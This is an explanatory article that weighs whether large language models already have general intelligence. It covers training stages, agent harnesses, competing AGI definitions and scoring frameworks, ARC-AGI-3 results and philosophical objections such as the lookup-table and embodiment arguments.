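# Do large language models already have the components of general intelligence, and what would learning without human data require?

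## What is being claimed, and how are current models built?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Developers first train these models on a vast body of writing, most of it by people, and then train them to follow instructions, work through problems and use software tools. General intelligence roughly means competence across a broad range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, and a machine that has it is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Researchers disagree about whether LLMs already have general intelligence, and about whether a machine that learned mostly from human writing could ever far surpass the people who wrote it.

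These disagreements usually arrive in a bundle. At least three claims are in there, and evidence for one often has little bearing on another.

### Three claims

The *arrival claim* is that current models are already generally intelligent. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, four professors at the University of California San Diego, made it in a Comment for *Nature*. Erika Johnson, who described the essay for the university, reports their argument that people count as generally intelligent even though no individual can do every cognitive task, so a machine should not have to meet a higher standard. In September 2026, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said of his company's GPT-6 Astra, "I do think we're there", but the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that he gave no definition or test. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*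 judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to be only "almost" there, because the model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

The *scaling claim* is the forecast that the present architecture will reach general intelligence with more data and computing power, plus additions that researchers already know how to make. Few people state it that directly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, comes close in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where he treats better next-token prediction as the main source of surprising new capabilities and expects more of them as prediction improves. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that many researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI also think LLMs can still improve a lot.

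The *experience claim* is that only a system that learns from its own experience can go far beyond people. Its best-known proponent is David Silver, who led research on reinforcement learning at DeepMind until 2026. Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error, in which actions that earn more reward become more likely. According to Fortune (2026), Silver argued that RL was the only route to an AI that could surpass human knowledge, and he has left DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence, based on that view.

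The claim that LLMs already have general intelligence is compatible with the claim that superhuman ability will come mainly from learning by experience. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) credit LLMs with "a sweeping level of generality" but expect superhuman ability to come from agents that learn "predominantly from experience". Chen and his co-authors leave room for this view because they distinguish general intelligence from superintelligence and argue only that LLMs have the former.

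Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, rejects the arrival claim and gives the scaling claim about even odds. In Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, he predicts that AGI will arrive within two to three years. He puts the chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing at roughly 50%, according to the news outlet Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* lists the gaps he sees, which include learning from new experience after training (continual learning), memory, and consistent reasoning. The scaling claim is unclear about whether continual learning counts as a "known" addition, since people can name it without having a method for it. The answer determines whether Hassabis is a supporter or a doubter of the claim.

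Researchers can reject the scaling claim without accepting Silver's position. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has said that scaling LLMs alone will not reach human-level AI. He proposes combining a system that learns passively from sights, sounds and words with another that acts and learns from the consequences. Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind scientist, wants to combine a language model with explicit symbolic reasoning instead, as Transformer reports.

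The arrival claim does imply the scaling claim, because if current models are already generally intelligent, then the present architecture has reached general intelligence. Anyone who accepts the first claim and denies the second must be using two definitions of general intelligence. This is easy to do by accident, for example by applying the standard of an ordinary adult to the first claim and that of a great scientist to the second.

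The experience claim is the most vulnerable of the three to a counterexample because it includes the word "only". A single LLM that far surpassed people by learning from human text would refute it. But finished LLMs do not learn from human text alone, so what an LLM that surpassed people would prove depends on how developers made it.

### Predicting the next token

Software first cuts text into *tokens*, which are whole words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In nearly all current LLMs, the layers follow the transformer design, which a team at Google introduced in 2017.

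The distinctive part of a transformer is *attention*, which moves information between positions in the text. For example, in the sentence "Anna lent Priya the violin because she had a concert", the network computes three lists of numbers at each position, called a query, a key and a value. To process "she", a layer multiplies the query at that position with the key at each position up to and including it, then rescales the results so that they are positive and add up to 1. If the resulting weights are 0.7 for "Priya", 0.2 for "Anna" and 0.1 spread over the rest, the layer updates the position of "she" by adding 70% of the value from "Priya", 20% of the value from "Anna" and smaller shares of the rest. The numbers that produce the queries, keys and values are learned in training, not programmed as a rule about pronouns. Each layer has many such attention units working side by side.

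After attention, a second block transforms each position separately, and the next layer repeats both steps with different numbers. At the end, the network gives a probability for every token on the list. To generate text, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

The numbers that training adjusts are the *weights*, and large models have hundreds of billions of them. *Pretraining*, the first and largest stage, adjusts the weights to make the loss small on real text. For a text of N tokens the loss is

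loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(true next token)

where p is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the text continues "on the mat" and the network gave the three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 1.39, and their average is 0.77. "Mat" costs the most because the network gave it the lowest probability. An algorithm called gradient descent then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. If many such steps raised "mat" to 0.5, the loss on this fragment would fall to 0.54.

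The same arithmetic explains why Pachocki calls a pretrained model a compressor. With logarithms to base 2, the three tokens take 1, 0.32 and 2 bits, so a code built on the model's predictions could store the fragment in about 3.3 bits, and better predictions would reduce that number.

Pachocki reports this average loss, which he calls log-perplexity, on code from OpenAI's codebase that the company kept out of training. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The model that began to produce what he calls groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems scored about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the models gave the correct token rose from 37% to 40% to 47%. This change looks small given the difference in ability, and Pachocki concedes that it was not clear in advance which abilities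 would appear at which loss.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate from OpenAI's figures for 13 models that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Raschka (2026) takes the figures as confirmation that, in the words of his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. That seems right, and it removes one argument against the scaling claim, that pretraining had plateaued. It doesn't establish the claim, because the data come from one company's code, nobody knows the lowest possible loss, and a lower loss does not correspond to any particular task.

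People supply nearly everything the model learns from at this stage. They wrote most of the text, and developers choose and filter it. No one has to label the text, because the correct answer to each prediction is the token that comes next.

### From predictor to problem solver

A model that has only been pretrained continues documents. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, because exam papers and online forums contain both patterns. *Instruction tuning* makes answers more likely. Developers collect requests paired with good responses and train the network on the responses, with the same loss as in pretraining. People write many of these examples, and other models now produce some.

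Developers usually add a round of training on preferences. People compare pairs of responses, a second network learns to predict which response they would prefer, and RL trains the LLM to produce responses that the second network scores highly. AI feedback increasingly replaces some of the human judgements.

The next stage is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), where a program checks the outcome. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at writing a function, and two pass the tests. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average is 0.25. One common family of methods subtracts this average from each reward, so each success scores +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely, in proportion to these scores. If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the model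 learns nothing, so the problems have to be near the limit of its current ability.

Nobody needs to show the model how to solve the problem, but people usually supply the problems, the tests or reference answers, and the practice environment. They also pretrain the model so that it can make a sensible first attempt.

Researchers disagree about how much this stage contributes, even within the companies that do it. Pachocki describes fine-tuning and RL as ways to "elicit the latent capabilities" of a pretrained model. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that RL "teaches" models to do things such as solve science problems and write code. Transformer credits RLVR with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, but says most of what models know still comes from pretraining.

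Pachocki himself gives a reason not to rely too heavily on the word "elicit". Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, has drastically increased capability without lowering pretraining loss. Pretraining loss therefore fails to capture much of what makes a finished model useful. This matters a lot for the experience claim because RLVR is already a narrow form of learning from experience, in which the model acts, something outside it responds, and the weights change. An LLM that surpassed people after heavy RLVR would not clearly support either side.

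### The harness

A trained network only maps text to probabilities. To do a job that takes hours, it needs a *harness*, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions during a task. Developers call the network and harness together an agent.

The harness sends the model a goal, a description of the available tools and a record of events so far. The model outputs text, which may include a request in an agreed format, such as a command to run a program. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. This continues until the model outputs a final answer or the harness reaches a limit. The weights normally stay fixed, so anything the agent retains between sessions is stored in notes and files that the harness feeds back in.

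The harness can greatly affect a model's measured ability. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can work out the rules and goal of unfamiliar environments without written instructions. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the test-maker's standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. So a claim that a model has or lacks some ability is incomplete unless it specifies the harness. People still write most of what goes into a harness, including its tools and permissions.

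### Independence from human data

"Learning without human data" can mean several things, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind. A system may do without:

- human examples, such as text, recorded games or worked solutions to imitate
- human-written tasks, because it sets its own problems
- human-made rewards or checkers, because something other than a rule or program that people wrote tells it whether it succeeded
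- a human-built environment, because it learns somewhere that nobody constructed for its training

A system can meet one of these without meeting another. A robot that learned from human demonstrations may go on practising in an ordinary kitchen, which nobody built for training, but it still depends on human examples. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, used no human games, but people chose which games it would learn, wrote the simulated board and defined what counts as a win.

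| System | Human examples | Human-written tasks | Human-made reward or checker | Human-built environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM with instruction tuning and RLVR | Needs them | Needs them | Needs them | Needs it |
| Pretrained LLM that invents its own coding problems | Needs them, through pretraining | Does without | Needs one, such as a program that runs the code | Needs it |
| AlphaZero | Does without | Needs a game, but makes its own opponents | Needs the rule for winning | Needs it |

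Even the most ambitious current plan does not clearly drop all four. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, whose firm has invested in Silver's intended system, describe it as "No pre-training. No imitation." They then say it learns "in a world built to teach it". That would remove human examples, but someone would still have to build the world and make sure it teaches the right things.

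All of this depends on a learning algorithm, the procedure that uses data to change a model's weights. In every system so far, people designed either the algorithm or the search that found it. The human share of the design work may be shrinking. Pachocki reports "meaningful design contributions coming from AI" in OpenAI's most recent models, though he attributes the steep improvement of 2026 mostly to long-running research and investment in computing.

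## What counts as a component of general intelligence, and how do models score?

Whether current models are generally intelligent depends on the definition, and researchers' definitions differ widely. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter rate a system by what it achieves, while François Chollet rates it by how efficiently it learns. Neither definition names any components. More recent frameworks from the Center for AI Safety and Google DeepMind list human mental abilities and check a system against that list.

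### Definitions without a list of abilities

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula gives an agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The agent is a rule that picks each action in light of everything that has happened so far. An environment is anything that takes in actions and returns observations and rewards. E contains all the environments that a computer program could simulate, with rewards scaled so that none pays out more than 1 in total. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates that environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments dominate the sum.

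Suppose there were only two environments, whose shortest programs were 5 and 10 bits long. Their weights would be 1/32 and 1/1,024. An agent that earned 0.9 in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one would score about 0.028. An agent that earned 0.5 in the simple environment and the maximum of 1 in the complex one would score about 0.017.

Memory, reasoning and learning aren't terms in the formula, but they indirectly raise an agent's score. An agent starts out not knowing which environment it is in, so it has to explore, remember what happened and adjust its behaviour to earn much reward across many environments.

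Nobody can calculate this score for a real system, because no program can work out K for every environment. K also depends on the programming language used to write the descriptions. Switching to a language that shortened one environment's program by 10 bits would multiply that environment's weight by about a thousand. The definition clearly states what generality means, but it doesn't help grade an LLM.

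Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy almost any amount of it with built-in knowledge or with practice. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In his formula, each task contributes roughly

difficulty of generalization / (prior knowledge + experience)

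and the score is a weighted average over tasks. The numerator is large when the situations a system has to handle differ a lot from those it has prepared for. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 20 hands and the other after two million. Legg and Hutter's formula would separate them only by the rewards that the slower one missed while it was learning. For Chollet, the difference in practice is the whole point.

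For an LLM, pretraining goes into the denominator, so its vast knowledge counts against it until it does something the training text did not prepare it for. Nobody knows how to measure that denominator for a model trained on much of the internet. To get around this, Chollet designed puzzles that need almost no specialised knowledge, which became the ARC-AGI tests. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that now runs the tests, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill that people can, "as efficiently as a human can".

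### Checklists from human psychology

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They derive ten component abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many different tests and grouping the tests on which the same people tend to do well. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks for each ability and count each ability as 10% of the total score.

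| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that satisfies several constraints | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
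| Long-term memory storage | Recall the main conflict in a film from last weekend | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Spot which flat pattern cannot fold into a cube | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two rhythms match | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy out a passage against the clock | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

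Most of the 30 points between the two models came from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Both scored zero on memory storage because neither could stably retain new information from recent experience. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on the framework's website, so the 57% is the score of GPT-5, a system more than a year older than the strongest current ones. At least one of GPT-5's zeros is probably out of date. It got no credit for "adaptation", which means working out an unstated rule from feedback, but newer models have become very good at a harder version of that task.

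Hendrycks and colleagues say a score of 100% describes a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, so plenty of college graduates would fall short. GPT-4 got zero for vision and hearing because the version they graded could not process images or sound. A blind mathematician would also lose most of the ten points for vision, and few people would conclude that she lacks general intelligence.

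Anyone can use the framework to grade a system by hand, with the best tests available at the time instead of a fixed exam. Two careful graders might reach different totals.

Google DeepMind's list comes from a broader range of sources in psychology and neuroscience. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) names eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. It adds problem solving and social cognition, which each draw on several of the others. Legg is a co-author.

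The two lists overlap only partly. Hendrycks and colleagues assign 30% of the total score to knowledge, literacy and mathematics, and GPT-5 earned 29 of those 30 points. Burnell and colleagues treat knowledge as part of memory and learning as a separate faculty. They omit speed because it depends partly on hardware. The same LLM could therefore look more or less complete depending on which list an evaluator used.

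Burnell and colleagues propose to fill in such a profile in three stages:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty, with questions that its developers have not seen.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
3. Place the system within the range of human scores on each faculty.

They regard a score below the human median on even one faculty as a significant weakness. Most people have such a weakness. If the ten faculties were independent, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all of them. If scores were normally distributed and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, about one in eleven would be. Chen and his co-authors use a related point to argue for the arrival claim.

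Unlike the Hendrycks framework, the protocol has no published scores yet. Burnell and colleagues illustrate it with hypothetical systems and find large gaps in the available tests. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, therefore announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of five abilities, half of those on the protocol's list: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Results are due on 1 June 2026. Even a successful contest would produce better tests before it settled anything about the models.

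### What one zero does to a total

GPT-5's 57% is the ordinary average of its ten scores, which are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30 on a scale of 0 to 100. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of their product, would be 0 because the score for memory storage is 0. Which average is more appropriate depends on whether strength in one ability can make up for the absence of another.

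Hendrycks and colleagues don't think strength in one ability can always make up for weakness in another. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, and they warn that a system could score 90% overall and still have a form of amnesia. They recommend reporting the score for each ability along with the total, but their total still lets strengths fully offset weaknesses.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to find a middle position with a family of averages:

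M(p) = ((1/n) × Σ sᵢ^p)^(1/p)

Here n is the number of abilities and sᵢ is the score on each. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%. The GPT-5 figure is based on a slightly different total of 58%.

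The 24% is less reliable than it looks because it depends on how Fourati handles zero scores. A single zero would make the result zero for every p at or below 0, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. With that floor, GPT-5's geometric mean is 16%, but with a floor of one trillionth, the same scores would give about 4%.

Geometric means are also very sensitive to scores near zero. If GPT-5 had scored one point out of ten for memory storage instead of zero, its geometric mean would have risen from 0% to 49%, while its ordinary average would have risen from 57% to 58%. Neither increase seems a sensible estimate of the value of a barely working memory.

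Fourati argues that the 24% is more realistic than the 58% because it is closer to the roughly 18% that GPT-5 Pro scored on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar puzzles. This is weak support because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average over mental abilities have no common unit, so they can be close by chance.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, argues that general intelligence is a cluster of abilities together with whatever keeps them working as a group, rather than a flat checklist. A slow system can still learn and reason, but one that retains nothing can't build on its experience, so the two should not lose the same number of points.

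Reynolds suggests weighting each ability mainly by how strongly it correlates with general ability in people. Strangely, the illustrative weights give memory storage only 7%, which would raise GPT-5's total from 57% to about 64%. This is probably because people who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others. Hardly anyone is excellent at mathematics but unable to form new memories, so data about ordinary people contain almost no information about how much damage completely lacking one ability would do. Reynolds presents the weights as a provisional starting point and wants experiments that degrade one ability in an AI system and measure the effect on the others.

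A second objection from Reynolds is easier to act on. A model might score 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems tomorrow, in a new session without the earlier context, and a single test would record only the 70%. Reynolds proposes retesting systems after delays and without outside aids, checking whether they retain what they were taught, and measuring whether they correct their own mistakes. These checks would provide evidence about an ability regardless of its weight in the total score.

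### Unfamiliar games

The ARC-AGI series tests whether a system can work out something new. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for example by filling each enclosed area with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, uses turn-based games instead. One resembles a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player gets no instructions and has to try actions, see what they do, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win. A model receives a text version of each frame and the number of the current level.

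ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. It paid them $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed. About ten people attempted each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them completed. Its statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all.

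The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on efficiency as well as success. It compares the number of actions a player takes on each level with the median for the people who completed that level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official gameplay records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. A lower human average makes OpenAI's models look better, but the estimate shows why a model's percentage should not be compared with an assumed human score of 100%.

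The best frontier model scored 0.50% when the test appeared. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's own context-management features.

With OpenAI's features, Astra at its maximum reasoning setting needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines, even once machines could finish the games.

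In its notes, Astra invented a compact shorthand for the state of a game. One entry recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, and that the player was facing west and carrying nothing. In other notes, Astra planned sequences of moves. ARC Prize describes these notes as symbolic world models, meaning representations that Astra could use to predict what an action would do.

This is strong evidence against the view that LLMs can handle only what they have seen before, but it doesn't yet measure intelligence in Chollet's sense. Counting actions captures experience within the game but leaves out what a model practised in training. A person who needs 40 moves and a model that needs 20 may have started with very different amounts of preparation. The games limit this problem by requiring very little outside knowledge, but they can't remove it, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much practice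 Astra had with similar puzzles.

### Does the ability belong to the model or the harness?

OpenAI attributed GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to the model repeatedly losing its earlier reasoning. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older material instead of dropping it, a technique called compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

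| Model | Minimal harness | Harness that retains reasoning | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% | Public |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | Unpublished |

The rows use different games, so comparisons between them are only rough, but they suggest that both the model and the harness affect scores. Sol scored far below Astra even with retained reasoning, so most of that difference must come from the models. Within each row the weights stayed the same, so the improvement must come from the harness.

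The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's features and reasoning set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum reasoning without those features. There was presumably little hidden reasoning to retain at that setting, so much of the benefit probably came from better management of the game's history. The article also corrects a widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which The Next Web had itself published. Those scores came from different harnesses.

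The Next Web's headline goes too far, though. The model has to work out what a lever does in an unfamiliar game. The harness only stores and summarises the conversation, which determines how much of its earlier work the model can still use. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a different criticism from independent researchers, that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimization. That may be true of other tests, but ARC Prize's description of the OpenAI features mentions only retained reasoning and compaction, not hints about the games.

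Harnesses can add more than memory. In another experiment, ARC Prize let Astra run its own code, and Astra wrote route planners and simulations for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers had no such help. Strands Agents, which makes open-source agent software, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness, compared with the official score of 30.16%. This self-reported score would need checking on unpublished games, because a developer can tune software to games it has already seen.

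The frameworks disagree about how to treat this kind of help. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses a strength to hide a weakness, for example by feeding a very long record back into the model to make up for missing long-term memory. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose the parts and may be unable to separate them. They admit this is a little like deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator, so they propose giving people and machines the same aids.

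By that rule, retained reasoning is the fairer condition for comparing Astra with people, who could remember their own thoughts from one move to the next. The standard harness is fairer for comparing models with one another, because every developer's model uses the same interface. It also tests the ability to judge what is worth writing down, which people need in daily life. Astra's 62.7% probably reflects both some weakness in that judgement and the removal of retained reasoning, which OpenAI builds into its own products.

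ARC Prize now reports the two results separately because they measure different things. It expects a future AGI to solve the games with the standard harness, which Astra hasn't done. Even with the 99.9% result, ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" but does not claim that the model is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people deal with. Success at them also doesn't change the zero for long-term memory storage, because keeping notes until the end of a game is much easier than remembering a week later what was learned from it.

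## What is the argument that current models are already generally intelligent?

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) that LLMs had crossed the line from narrow to general intelligence. Earlier programs could do only the tasks engineers had trained them for. An LLM could attempt almost any task someone could put into words, in dozens of languages, and pick up a new one from a few examples in the prompt. They compared these models with ENIAC, the 1945 machine that counts as the first general-purpose electronic computer even though later ones far outperform it.

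The current dispute is mostly about the *Nature* Comment by the four San Diego professors. In outline, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argue that:

1. People have general intelligence.
2. People recognise it in one another from behaviour, without looking inside anyone's head.
3. It requires neither perfection nor mastery of every task.
4. Current LLMs converse like people and perform like experts in many fields, though they have not made revolutionary discoveries.
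5. The best explanation of this performance is that they have general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues start from an informal definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They take this to mean enough breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and enough depth within each. They set no exact threshold, since any would be arbitrary, and rely instead on clear cases such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which lack it.

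Johnson describes three tiers of evidence they use. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as a gold medal at an olympiad or PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they don't require because few people achieve it. For conversation, they can cite a 2025 experiment at their own university in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.

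### People as the standard

Chen and colleagues set aside the view that even people lack general intelligence. They invoke Turing, but Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, isn't convinced that Turing would have set that view aside. Turing had a precise idea of a universal computer, which can imitate any other computer when given a description of it. It is unclear whether he would have applied that idea to intelligence.

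*Turing cycles* (2026) calls human-level intelligence a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer to the question in the *Nature* title could be yes in one sense and no in another. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) also denies that general intelligence is a unified capacity, and predicts that AI will combine superhuman skill with errors that few people would make.

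If they are right, the appeal to the best explanation is weakened. General intelligence cannot explain why a model is good at algebra, contract law and limericks if the term is only a name for being good at many such things. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, similarly argues that defining intelligence in terms of "cognitive" tasks is circular, because those are commonly understood as the tasks that require intelligence. He identifies intelligence with forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another, and he treats skill at mathematics or science as a consequence of these abilities.

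Chen and colleagues could drop the explanatory step and define general intelligence as broad and deep performance. That would make the argument cleaner, but an old counterexample would apply to it.

### The lookup table

In the same discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin raised the case of a machine that only looks up replies in a table listing every possible input and a good reply to each. The machine could pass any test conducted by keyboard, but nobody would call it intelligent, since the only intelligence involved was that of the people who filled in the table.

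No one could build this table. Suppose that every input is exactly 100 tokens long, roughly 75 English words, and that the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. The number of possible inputs is

50,000^100 = 5^100 × 10^400 ≈ 10^470

Most possible 100-token inputs would be gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, 10^100 inputs would remain, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

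Maudlin considers the table's size irrelevant. He argues that the table shows a system without intelligence could produce the right behaviour, and that once someone grants this, how large such a system must be is an open question. He says LLMs prove it can be much smaller than the universe.

He is right that the table refutes the definition, taken literally, but it does much less to weaken behaviour as evidence of intelligence. A model with hundreds of billions of weights can't store 10^470 replies, so it has to compute most of its replies from something far more compact. The table's physical impossibility therefore doesn't affect what "intelligence" means, but it matters a great deal when we judge what a real machine is doing. Maudlin's remark about LLMs also assumes that they are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

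Maudlin's better argument is that when people infer intelligence from someone's behaviour, they also know that the person has a human brain and isn't reading the answers off a phone. He compares this to shopping for fruit. A glance is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not if skilled workers have spent years making imitation apples. He would more readily credit a silicon-based alien with intelligence if it behaved as LLMs do, because the alien would presumably have evolved.

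This shows that the premise about behaviour is incomplete. Developers train LLMs on human writing, so a good imitation would produce human-sounding conversation, and the 73% is weak evidence. Correct solutions to unfamiliar problems should count for more because they are much harder to imitate.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would resist any requirement about how a system works. They distinguish empirical criticism ("that method won't succeed") from prescriptive criticism ("even if it passes the test, it must also be built in this way"), which they reject. If a test isn't good enough, they say, people should improve the test. That advice can't be right in principle, because the lookup table passes every test that uses text, but it seems sound for machines that someone could build.

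### Does a known mechanism rule out intelligence?

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects to treating people and LLMs as comparable black boxes. Nobody fully understands how the human mind works, but people designed LLMs and know that they work by statistically predicting tokens. He argues that this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, without appealing to intelligence.

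But "predicting tokens" doesn't explain why a model assigns a high probability to the correct next line of a proof. The argument is about the steps that produce an output, and Vannacci concedes that the models' complexity makes those steps difficult to retrace. He would accept a machine as intelligent only if its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour. That standard is too demanding, because we would still consider people intelligent if neuroscientists completely explained human behaviour.

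Feser compares LLMs to stage magicians. However convincing Penn and Teller become, their methods can produce only simulated magic. He thinks computers can likewise produce only simulated intelligence, because they respond to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning. He considers this a conceptual point, so he sees no competing explanations to weigh. The analogy works for magic because real magic would have to violate the laws of nature, but reasoning would not have to, unless one already believes that no physical process can reason.

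Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the *Nature* argument to functionalism, the theory that what makes something a mental state is what it does, whatever it is made of. Chen and colleagues do call intelligence "a functional property". They can therefore reply to Maudlin that a lookup table isn't intelligent, because functionalism is concerned with how internal states work together and a lookup table has almost no internal states. But they then have to admit that behaviour alone doesn't settle whether a model is intelligent. Researchers also have to look inside the models to find out, for example, whether they have internal world models or merely recombine their training text.

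### The embodiment objection

Chen and colleagues regard requiring a body for intelligence as a human bias. They say people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and his physical limitations did not make him less intelligent.

Daniel Story replied on Daily Nous that Chen and colleagues shift their definition of general intelligence. They first define it by the cognitive tasks that people can do. When critics point out that some of those tasks involve moving and handling things, Chen and colleagues call the standard biased towards humans, although they chose it themselves. Story says the radio alien may well be intelligent, but it would not have *general* intelligence by their definition. In the same discussion, Will Conner objected to the comparison with Hawking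 because Hawking had a body and pursued his own goals.

Chen and colleagues could answer that "almost all" leaves room for exceptions, or that controlling a body isn't a cognitive task. The frameworks from the previous section disagree on whether it is one. Hendrycks and colleagues have no category for movement, while Burnell and colleagues include actions under "generation". The simplest fix would be to make the narrower but still remarkable claim that current models are competent at almost all cognitive tasks that don't need a body.

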